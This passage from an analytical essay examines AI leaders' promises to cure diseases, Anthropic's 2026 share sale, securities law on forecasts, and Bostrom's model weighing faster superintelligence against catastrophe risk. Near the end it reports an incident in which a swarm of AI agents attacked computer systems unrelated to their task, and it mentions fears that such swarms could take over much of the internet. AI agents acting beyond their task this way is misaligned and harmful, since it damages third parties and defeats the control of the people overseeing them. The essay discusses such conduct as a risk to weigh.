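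Anthropic says that only governments can set rules for the whole industry and fully support workers through the transition. It would support regulation to slow the replacement of workers if unemployment reached 10%, as long as the rules applied to every developer. A law requiring all developers to cut their sales of worker-replacing products by 10% would reduce use by 10%, if it also covered imports. If a company with 30% of the market stopped selling these products and rivals took up 90% of its sales, use would fall by only 3%.

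## Why do companies make these promises, and who can hold them to account?

Leaders of AI companies promise results that depend on drug trials, hospitals and hiring, though their companies have little control over any of these. One explanation is that a promise can help a company long before anyone finds out whether it will come true.

### What a promise does before it comes true

Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente summarised research on this subject in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They treat expectations as a force that shapes a technology, as well as guesses that turn out right or wrong. A bold promise attracts investors and staff, and gives politicians a reason to tolerate costs and risks. In earlier work, van Lente had described how a promise can become an obligation:

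1. Researchers or a company announce that a technology could do something valuable.
2. Funders believe them and pay for the work.
3. The people who took the money now have to deliver, and rivals join in because they fear being left behind.
4. All this activity makes the original promise look more credible, which attracts more money.

Moore's law is the classic example of a prediction that helped to make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace, and chipmakers and their suppliers then planned their research around that pace. The claim that AI will accelerate biology could partly come true in the same way, by drawing money and talented people into the field. A deadline for curing Alzheimer's is different, because investment can't make a drug work if it has the wrong target.

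Failed promises can damage a whole field. Doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in 1990. By 1995 a panel advising the US National Institutes of Health had concluded that researchers and their sponsors were overselling their results. Many investors left after a teenage volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999. The early promises had made a slow start look like failure, but the idea was sound, and the FDA eventually approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017.

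Borup and colleagues also discuss what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough. People who do the research know its weaknesses, and people committed to a rival approach doubt it too. Confidence is highest among people in between, such as managers and investors, who rely on the work but don't see its problems every day. Leaders of AI companies are close to AI but a step removed from clinical trials, so by this theory they would be too confident about medicine. The theory fits Amodei imperfectly, since he trained as a biophysicist and worked in a cancer laboratory.

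Governments make such promises too. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and used that picture to justify spending on it. The historian Lee Vinsel argues that critics can also feed the excitement when they accept a technology's makers' claims about how powerful it is, which he calls "criti-hype". On this view, a warning that AI could destroy humanity also advertises the product, although that doesn't make the warning false.

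### Do the founders believe it?

A promise can be both sincere and useful to the company that makes it. Amodei argued for his medical forecast at length in October 2024, two years before the share sale, though Anthropic already depended on private investors. He also set out his caveats, which would be odd if he only wanted to impress people.

In the same essay, Amodei said he had rarely talked about AI's benefits because he worried that AI companies would sound like propagandists, and because he disliked hearing their leaders describe the future as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers the dangers at similar length. In it, he asks for "careful and well-considered" discussion of both risks and benefits, and criticises people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

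Amodei also has a personal reason to care. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most patients only a few years later. Someone with that experience might well believe that faster research saves lives, and feel impatient with people who call ten years unrealistic.

However, sincerity is weak evidence of accuracy. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund them. So even if the forecast is far too optimistic, most of the people running these companies will probably believe it.

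### From August to November 2026

By the summer of 2026, people had heard the promise to cure cancer often enough to find it irritating. In June, Demsas (2026) wrote in the online magazine The Argument that AI companies "keep promising a medical miracle" and that not everyone believed them.

Amodei seemed to agree. In a long post on X on 15 August, he called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché and said the companies had not delivered. He blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way" to cheat them (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that the "thing that will work is actually curing cancer" and rejected the idea of a cheerful marketing campaign.

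Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and, in Ma's paraphrase, vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

Some replies challenged his remedy. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) describes one from an OpenAI employee, who pointed out that drug companies constantly produce medical advances but are still among the least trusted businesses. The employee thought people would also judge AI companies on their prices, their lobbying and who ended up with the power. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who favours open models, replied that the answer was to make AI widely available.

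Sam Altman made a similar point about power on David Senra's podcast the following week. He complained that "some people in the AI field" were in effect offering cheap goods and a cure for all disease if the public gave up its say over the future "in the name of safety". He mocked this as a message to "dear peasants" and called it "a terrible sales pitch". He named nobody, but The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* infers that he meant Amodei, and notes that Altman himself had suggested a year earlier that 10 gigawatts of computing might cure cancer.

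Altman had an interest in making a rival look arrogant, but he objected to the bargain, not the forecast, so his objection would still apply even if the cures arrived on time. Amodei might answer that he has also called for limits on the power of AI companies, including his own.

On 10 November Anthropic (2026) launched its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors before a company sells shares. It offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. The video with the "relics of the past" forecast came out the same day, less than three months after the post on X. Amodei could fairly say that a forecast he believes is not an empty promise. But he had written that most people found this kind of claim deceptive, and he had not announced a cure between the post and the video.

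The forecast was a small part of the pitch. The video is about 42 minutes long, according to TechSpot, and much of it covers products, customers and finances. Investors could also see that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than 12 times what it was a year earlier. The Associated Press reported that the company sold its shares at $83, above the advertised range. Given that growth, nobody can tell whether the promise about cancer raised the price.

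### The November criticism

The former German health minister Karl Lauterbach and the cardiologist Eric Topol called the ten-year goal impossible. Constantin reports that other doctors and a biotechnology executive, Rami Elghandour, also objected. Elghandour said that using such a claim to sell shares reeked "of desperation". Most of the objections were about the timescale, as was one from Eli Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks.

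Gary Marcus collected many of the reactions. He called the promise about mental illness "absolute fantasy" and had already said he wouldn't buy the shares. Some of the people he quotes are friendlier to AI. Rod Wong, a doctor who describes himself as an "AI bull", expects drug development to become much faster but listed required steps, including animal experiments, manufacturing and talks with the FDA. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes Topol as a self-declared "superfan" of Demis Hassabis. Criticism from people like these is more informative than criticism from people who already dislike AI.

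Many of the critics were replying to a post with 2.45 million views that said Amodei had predicted the diseases "will be cured". His actual words, about the diseases becoming a relic of the past, were arguably stronger, because a disease can have a cure and still kill millions of people, as tuberculosis does.

### Is it like Theranos?

Marcus wrote that the promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush, and several others made the same comparison. Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

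Holmes misdescribed Theranos's existing technology and business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, found that Theranos's own device could perform only a few tests and that the company ran most others on other companies' machines. Holmes also falsely said that the US military was using the technology in Afghanistan. Theranos told investors it would bring in more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it brought in little more than $100,000.

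Holmes and Amodei made different kinds of claims, although the journalist Charlotte Alter asked what the difference was, since in her view both used "can" to mean that something might one day be possible. Holmes had told investors that the device already worked. Her lawyers argued at trial that she had sincerely believed in the technology's future, but that belief could not excuse false statements about what it could already do. Amodei's forecast concerns 2036, he introduced it with "I think", and nobody could have shown it to be false by inspecting Anthropic in November 2026.

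The comparison with Theranos doesn't support an accusation of fraud unless someone shows that Amodei didn't believe what he said. It works better as a warning that a confident founder can persuade investors who lack the expertise to check. It would be more apt if Anthropic exaggerated what its products do now. The founders' letter includes one claim about current products, that Anthropic's work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". An account of one such report suggests that this is accurate for the first draft but leaves out a few days of checking by a person. That omission is minor and not comparable to what Theranos did.

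### What securities law says about forecasts

If being wrong were enough to lose a lawsuit, few companies would publish forecasts at all. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress therefore created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products. It protects a company when investors sue over a forecast, in either of two main situations:

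- The company identified the statement as a forecast and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong.
- The investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Congress excluded from the safe harbour any statements made in connection with an initial public offering, which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the November sale as an initial public offering. The safe harbour also covers only companies that already have to file regular public reports, and Anthropic was not one at the time.

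A company can still lawfully make a forecast under the exclusion, but it must rely on defences that judges have developed. The exclusion matters less once the company is listed. If Amodei repeated his prediction to shareholders next year, the safe harbour might apply, but this is uncertain because the Act's definition mostly covers a company's own finances and plans, not the future of human health.

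*Adequate warnings.* Courts call the first of these defences "bespeaks caution". A well-known example involved Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the bond prospectus, the owners said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but they also explained in detail why it might not. When it didn't earn enough, bondholders sued, and in 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the warnings were specific. General warnings that all investments carry risk would not have been enough.

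Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that insurers might be unable to cover a disaster caused by AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

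But the test is whether the warnings are relevant, not how many pages they fill. A warning about rogue AI does little to help investors judge whether cancer will be gone by 2036. A warning that drug trials take years and most drugs fail would be more relevant. A court would also have to decide whether warnings in a long legal document protect a statement in a video that many people watched without reading the document.

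The words "I think" have legal significance. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The case concerned a company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Under this test, the questions about the video would be whether Amodei believed his forecast, and whether he needed to repeat the condition in his 2024 essay that the forecast period begins only when powerful AI exists.

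Courts also dismiss claims over *puffery*, which means statements so vague or boastful that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Amodei's remark in the video that AI could create "an age of miracles" is a likely example. The prediction about four named diseases in less than a decade is more specific, though a company could still argue that investors buy shares for the expected profits rather than the date of a medical advance. The defence is awkward for a company because its lawyers have to argue that reasonable investors would not have relied on what the chief executive said.

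Investors would also run out of time to sue before the forecast period ends in November 2036. They can sue over false statements in a registration statement without proving intent, and a related rule covers statements made in selling the shares. Both kinds of claim expire three years after the offering or sale, so in November 2029. Claims of deliberate fraud expire after five years, in November 2031. Investors would therefore have to show that the forecast was misleading when Amodei made it.

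### What regulators have punished

American regulators have already acted against companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice often called AI washing. The SEC protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers.

| Company | Claim | What regulators alleged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built such a system | $225,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
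| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed purchases | Workers did it by hand | Founder charged with fraud (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 payment (FTC, 2024) |
| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% on general text | Order to stop the claim (FTC, 2025) |

All four cases concerned what a product did at the time, not a forecast ten years ahead, so investigators could establish the facts by examining the product.

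Consumer law could still matter if companies moved these promises from investor videos into advertisements. The FTC expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it, and for health claims it asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". A company would need that evidence before advertising to patients that its chatbot could treat their cancer. The standard applies less clearly to a company telling investors that AI will one day end cancer.

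Securities law also protects only people who might lose money. The website The State of AI notes that the law's rules assume "the worst outcome is financial". A patient who delayed treatment because a cure seemed close would have no claim under them. According to TechSpot, an executive at the software company Palantir has said that some AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are confident AI will cure cancer. If the story is true, even insiders can take forecasts of a cure too literally.

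### Does the public believe it?

Amodei wrote that most people find the cancer claim deceptive, but the usual evidence doesn't quite show that, because a person can worry about AI and still expect it to cure diseases. Constantin, for example, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

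Answers to more specific questions are more hopeful. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew reported that 44% of American adults and 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. Only 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. In another Pew survey that year, about two-thirds of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small part in developing new medicines. Many Americans therefore seem to like the idea of medical AI while distrusting the technology in general. None of these surveys included a question about whether people believe that cancer will disappear within ten years.

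Some evidence supports the OpenAI employee's point that cures don't guarantee trust. Drug companies delivered COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, yet in 2023 Gallup found that only 18% of Americans had a positive view of the industry, the lowest it had recorded. Curing cancer would surely help an AI company's reputation, but people might still resent the company if the treatment was expensive or if it had put them out of work.

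Distrust also costs the companies money. According to Gizmodo, CNBC reported in August that Anthropic's prospectus would name public hostility to AI as a key risk. Alheli Picazo, one of the critics Marcus quotes, argued that fantastic predictions give people more reason to distrust both the chief executives and their products. If she is right, promises that please investors can make everyone else harder to win over.

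### Who else can check?

Ordinary shareholders have little power at Anthropic. The founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses the majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

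Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against both a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not patients, can sue to enforce that balance. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. This document could also list the promised benefits, with target dates and ways to measure progress.

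Journalists and employees have been the best check on false claims about existing products. The Wall Street Journal's John Carreyrou exposed Theranos in 2015 with help from people who had worked there. Reporters can do less about a forecast, because there may be no secret to uncover. They can still record the exact wording, notice when the company drops conditions from it, and ask about the forecast again each year. Scientists can judge quickly whether a schedule is possible, as they did in November. However, the certainty trough suggests that some of them will be too pessimistic about approaches that rival their own.

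Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are of limited use for assessing this promise. Suppose a contract pays $1 if cancer deaths fall by 90% by 2036, and a trader thinks the chance is 2%. To bet against it, she has to lock up her money for ten years. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she would pay no more than about 66 cents for a bet that she is 98% sure will return $1. So the market probability could be as high as 34% before she would bet against it.

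Markets can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money held, or by offering contracts on events only a year or two away, such as whether a particular cancer drug will pass its phase 3 trial. Companies could also give their own probabilities. Delaware law already requires Anthropic to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it is serving its public purpose. With almost no extra work, the company could include in that report its current estimate of the chance that cancer deaths will fall by 90% before Amodei's deadline, and explain any change since the last report.

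## Do the promised cures justify building AI faster?

The promise of cures is also an argument for building AI faster. If advanced AI would end the major diseases, people it would have saved die in every year of delay. According to Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, supporters of faster development call these deaths an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can name the people who died. Harris recalls that around the time of a US Senate forum on AI, people with cancer in their families seemed to put the hope of a cure above any reason to slow down.

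### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject did much to make its dangers widely known, but he now stresses that doing without it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He prefers this analogy to that of writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

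Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now instead of never raises life expectancy when:

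(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on ending ageing, which is a much bigger promise than curing cancer. The table applies the same formula to smaller benefits. Its last row uses the standard estimate that curing all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy.

| What successful AI brings | Average years left | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
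| The death rate of a 20-year-old, for life | 1,400 | 97% |
| Twenty extra years | 60 | 33% |
| A cure for all cancer and nothing else | 43 | 7% |

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, his formulas reduce the 97% to about 44%. A better quality of life after superintelligence would raise the figure again.

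Most people who want to slow AI down are asking for a delay, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. The best waiting time in his basic model is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the part in square brackets is less than 1, the best time to launch is now.

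| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The percentages at the top of the table are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but whom an earlier launch would have saved. This explains why one result in the table is to launch at once despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by only half a percentage point a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

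In his more realistic models, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore often recommends a pause of a few months or years at that point, and in many scenarios he would speed up development until then. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military programmes or become permanent. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

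Readers have responded to the paper differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up its message as "we should go for it" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), adding that slowing down might make sense at the very end. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the position accelerationism and found it "abhorrent".

### What a year's delay costs

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that slowing AI by a year would postpone, also by a year, a cure that prevents half of those deaths. The expected cost of the delay is then:

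10 million × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 million lives

If delaying AI led to about 1.5 million deaths that its cures would have prevented, that would be more people than die on the world's roads in a year. But with 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.02% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone also amounts to about 1.5 million deaths on average. On these assumptions, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it reduced the risk of such a catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points or more, for example from 5% to 4.98%.

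| What a year's delay postpones | Expected deaths | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for half of cancer deaths (30% chance) | 1.5 million | 0.02 points |
| A cure for all cancer (certain) | 10 million | 0.12 points |
| An end to all deaths (certain) | 60 million | 0.7 points |

Even the benefits in the last row, which far exceed what any company has promised, justify building AI a year sooner only if an extra year of safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.7 percentage points. Assuming that the survivors would live for 1,400 years doesn't raise this threshold, because a catastrophe would take those years from everyone.

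The medical assumptions in the table change the threshold by a factor of 40, but estimates of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI vary even more. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% can expect a delay to reduce it by at most 0.01 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 20% and thinks a year of research could halve it would expect a reduction of 10 points. A delay could even increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead. The answer therefore depends mainly on how much safer a year's delay would make AI, which we can't estimate from evidence about cancer drugs.

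These figures also show that Bostrom's reasoning supports much longer delays than he calculates. By using a death rate of 1 in 40, he in effect assumes that over 200 million people die each year, more than three times the real number. The mistake is easy to make because people do have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come towards the end of that time, not evenly throughout it. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the real death rate gives a best wait of about ten years instead of eight months. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, it becomes better to wait than to launch now.

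### Counting future generations

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future people from being born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would be 130 billion people over 1,000 years. If they count as much as people alive today, the highest threshold in the table falls from 0.7 points to about 0.04, and the lowest falls to about 0.001. Almost any delay that made AI safer would then be justified, even though it postponed cures.

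Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, when he showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction. He left future generations out of the 2026 model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in a note above the forum version he emphasises that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

Delay may not be safer, even if we count future people. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delay leaves them exposed for longer. Waiting tends to reduce the total risk if AI accounts for much of it, and to increase it if AI accounts for little.

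*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* raises the different objection that if AI replaced humanity, intelligent life from Earth could still spread through the universe, so the loss would be the eight billion people now alive and not the whole future. This objection holds only for someone who thinks a future full of AI systems would be about as valuable as one full of people. Anyone who doubts that such systems would be conscious, or would care about anything worthwhile, has good reason to reject it.

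### Could specialised tools deliver the cures?

Emilia Javorsky, the physician who blames poor data and bad incentives for medicine's slow progress, thinks the argument for speed starts from a false choice, because doctors could have much of the benefit without superintelligence. She told the Center for Humane Technology that today's medical advances come from "scientists building bespoke models off of highly curated data sets", mostly at universities and small companies.

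If she is right, fewer people would die because of a slowdown in the most advanced general models. For example, if specialised tools would deliver 60% of the expected gain against cancer anyway, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths instead of 1.5 million, and the break-even reduction in risk would be less than 0.01 percentage points.

Bostrom accepts this argument, though he thinks such gains are unlikely to come quickly because new treatments need long trials. In his example, specialised AI or ordinary research cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as would die in 9.5 years at the present death rate (5 years at that rate and 45 at a tenth of it). Progress with specialised AI is therefore a reason to be more patient about superintelligence.

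Javorsky also argues that the race is taking money from medicine. She contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, and says venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. The spending comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets worldwide private investment against the budget of one government agency and leaves out the more than $200 billion a year that drug companies spend on research. Investors who stopped building data centres also wouldn't necessarily fund cancer trials. But governments choose how much to spend on cancer research, and her warning against waiting for "some future genie" applies to them.

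The best reply to Javorsky is that a specialised tool speeds up only one step of research, and somebody still has to run the whole programme. Software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic can't decide which cause of a disease to investigate, or work out why an experiment failed. Transformer reports that enthusiasts instead expect superintelligent systems to run laboratories full of robots, design better experiments and find patterns in forgotten data. Amodei's "virtual biologist" is a version of this idea. If research mostly needs someone to coordinate many steps, narrow tools may never bring more than a small part of the benefit.

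That is a good case for general AI, but a weaker one for building superintelligence soon. The Claude models that designed working proteins are general models that already exist. Laboratories have hardly begun to use them and could continue even if development of their successors slowed. To justify building AI faster, supporters have to show that the next models would save many people whom today's models and specialised tools could not, and that clinical trials wouldn't delay the new cures anyway.

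### Who would be willing to wait?

Emma Pierson, who works on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has more reason than most to want a cure for cancer quickly. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly increases her risk of several cancers, including a chance of breast cancer that Transformer puts at roughly one in four. Soon after learning this, she met Dario Amodei, then a young researcher, at Stanford to talk about using AI to detect cancer, as she recalls in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. He became her mentor.

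Pierson now writes, "I will wait a little longer for a cure", even if that means losing her fertility, as long as it allows a more careful approach to AI. Her statement is a strong counterexample to the claim that only healthy people are in a position to worry about AI's risks. She can't speak for every patient, though, because her risk is spread over decades and some patients have only months to live.

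Suppose that a year's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but has a 30% chance of postponing the cure that a particular patient needs. If she has a 50% chance of dying during that year, the postponement lowers her chance of survival by 15 points, far more than the one point she gains from the lower risk of catastrophe, so she has good reason to want speed. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a year is about 0.07%, would lose only 0.02 points and has good reason to want caution.

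Bostrom draws the same distinction. He adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour building AI sooner, because those people are more likely to be old, sick or poor. People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want her to be cured sooner. Bostrom expects these wishes roughly to cancel out.

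### Can Amodei promise cures and ask for a slowdown?

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He says he feels the urgency personally because of his father's death and because he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. But he also calls on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly.

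Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been improving much faster, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk", and says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Bostrom likewise thinks safety work achieves most when researchers can study the real system.

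Someone can believe the boldest medical promises and still consistently want to slow AI down. Suppose that two years of slower progress cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 5% to 3%. That would save 166 million lives on average. If AI could end every death in the world, delaying that by two years would lead to about 120 million deaths. On the more modest cancer assumptions, the delay would lead to 3 million.

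His dates are harder to reconcile. The September essay's introduction contains both the 5-to-10-year forecast and the call for a slowdown, without adjusting one for the other. His second essay calling for slower development came out on 30 November, 20 days after the investor video. If a slowdown delayed the start of work on an Alzheimer's drug by two years, approval on the optimistic schedule would move from late 2035 to late 2037, a year after the video's deadline. He could reply that he wants to slow AI without halting it, and that today's models can start the work, but then the cures would depend less on the faster progress that Anthropic is selling.

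Anthropic's conduct is also open to question. ABC News reported on 5 November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei can fairly answer that one company can't slow the whole industry, which is why he proposes legislation in the same essay that would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

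The promised cures are a weak justification for Anthropic's own speed, as opposed to the industry's. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them, whereas people can greatly change the risks. If other companies would bring about the cures anyway, Anthropic adds little by racing those companies. Amodei's November defence of Anthropic rests mostly on safety. He argues that a leading firm with good practices pushes others to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that such a firm also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and complains that Amodei asserts AI's benefits more than he argues for them.

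Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, not one or two.

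Even if AI would end all deaths, a ten-year delay would do about as much harm as adding 7 percentage points of risk. The delay is worth it if ten years of safety work would steadily cut the risk from 25% to 5%. But if the first two years would achieve that whole reduction, waiting another eight could do nearly 6 points of harm by postponing cures, and would remove at most the remaining 5 points of risk. Lifland and Amodei could therefore agree on which diseases AI will cure and still disagree about how long to wait, if they expect safety work to reduce the risk at different rates.
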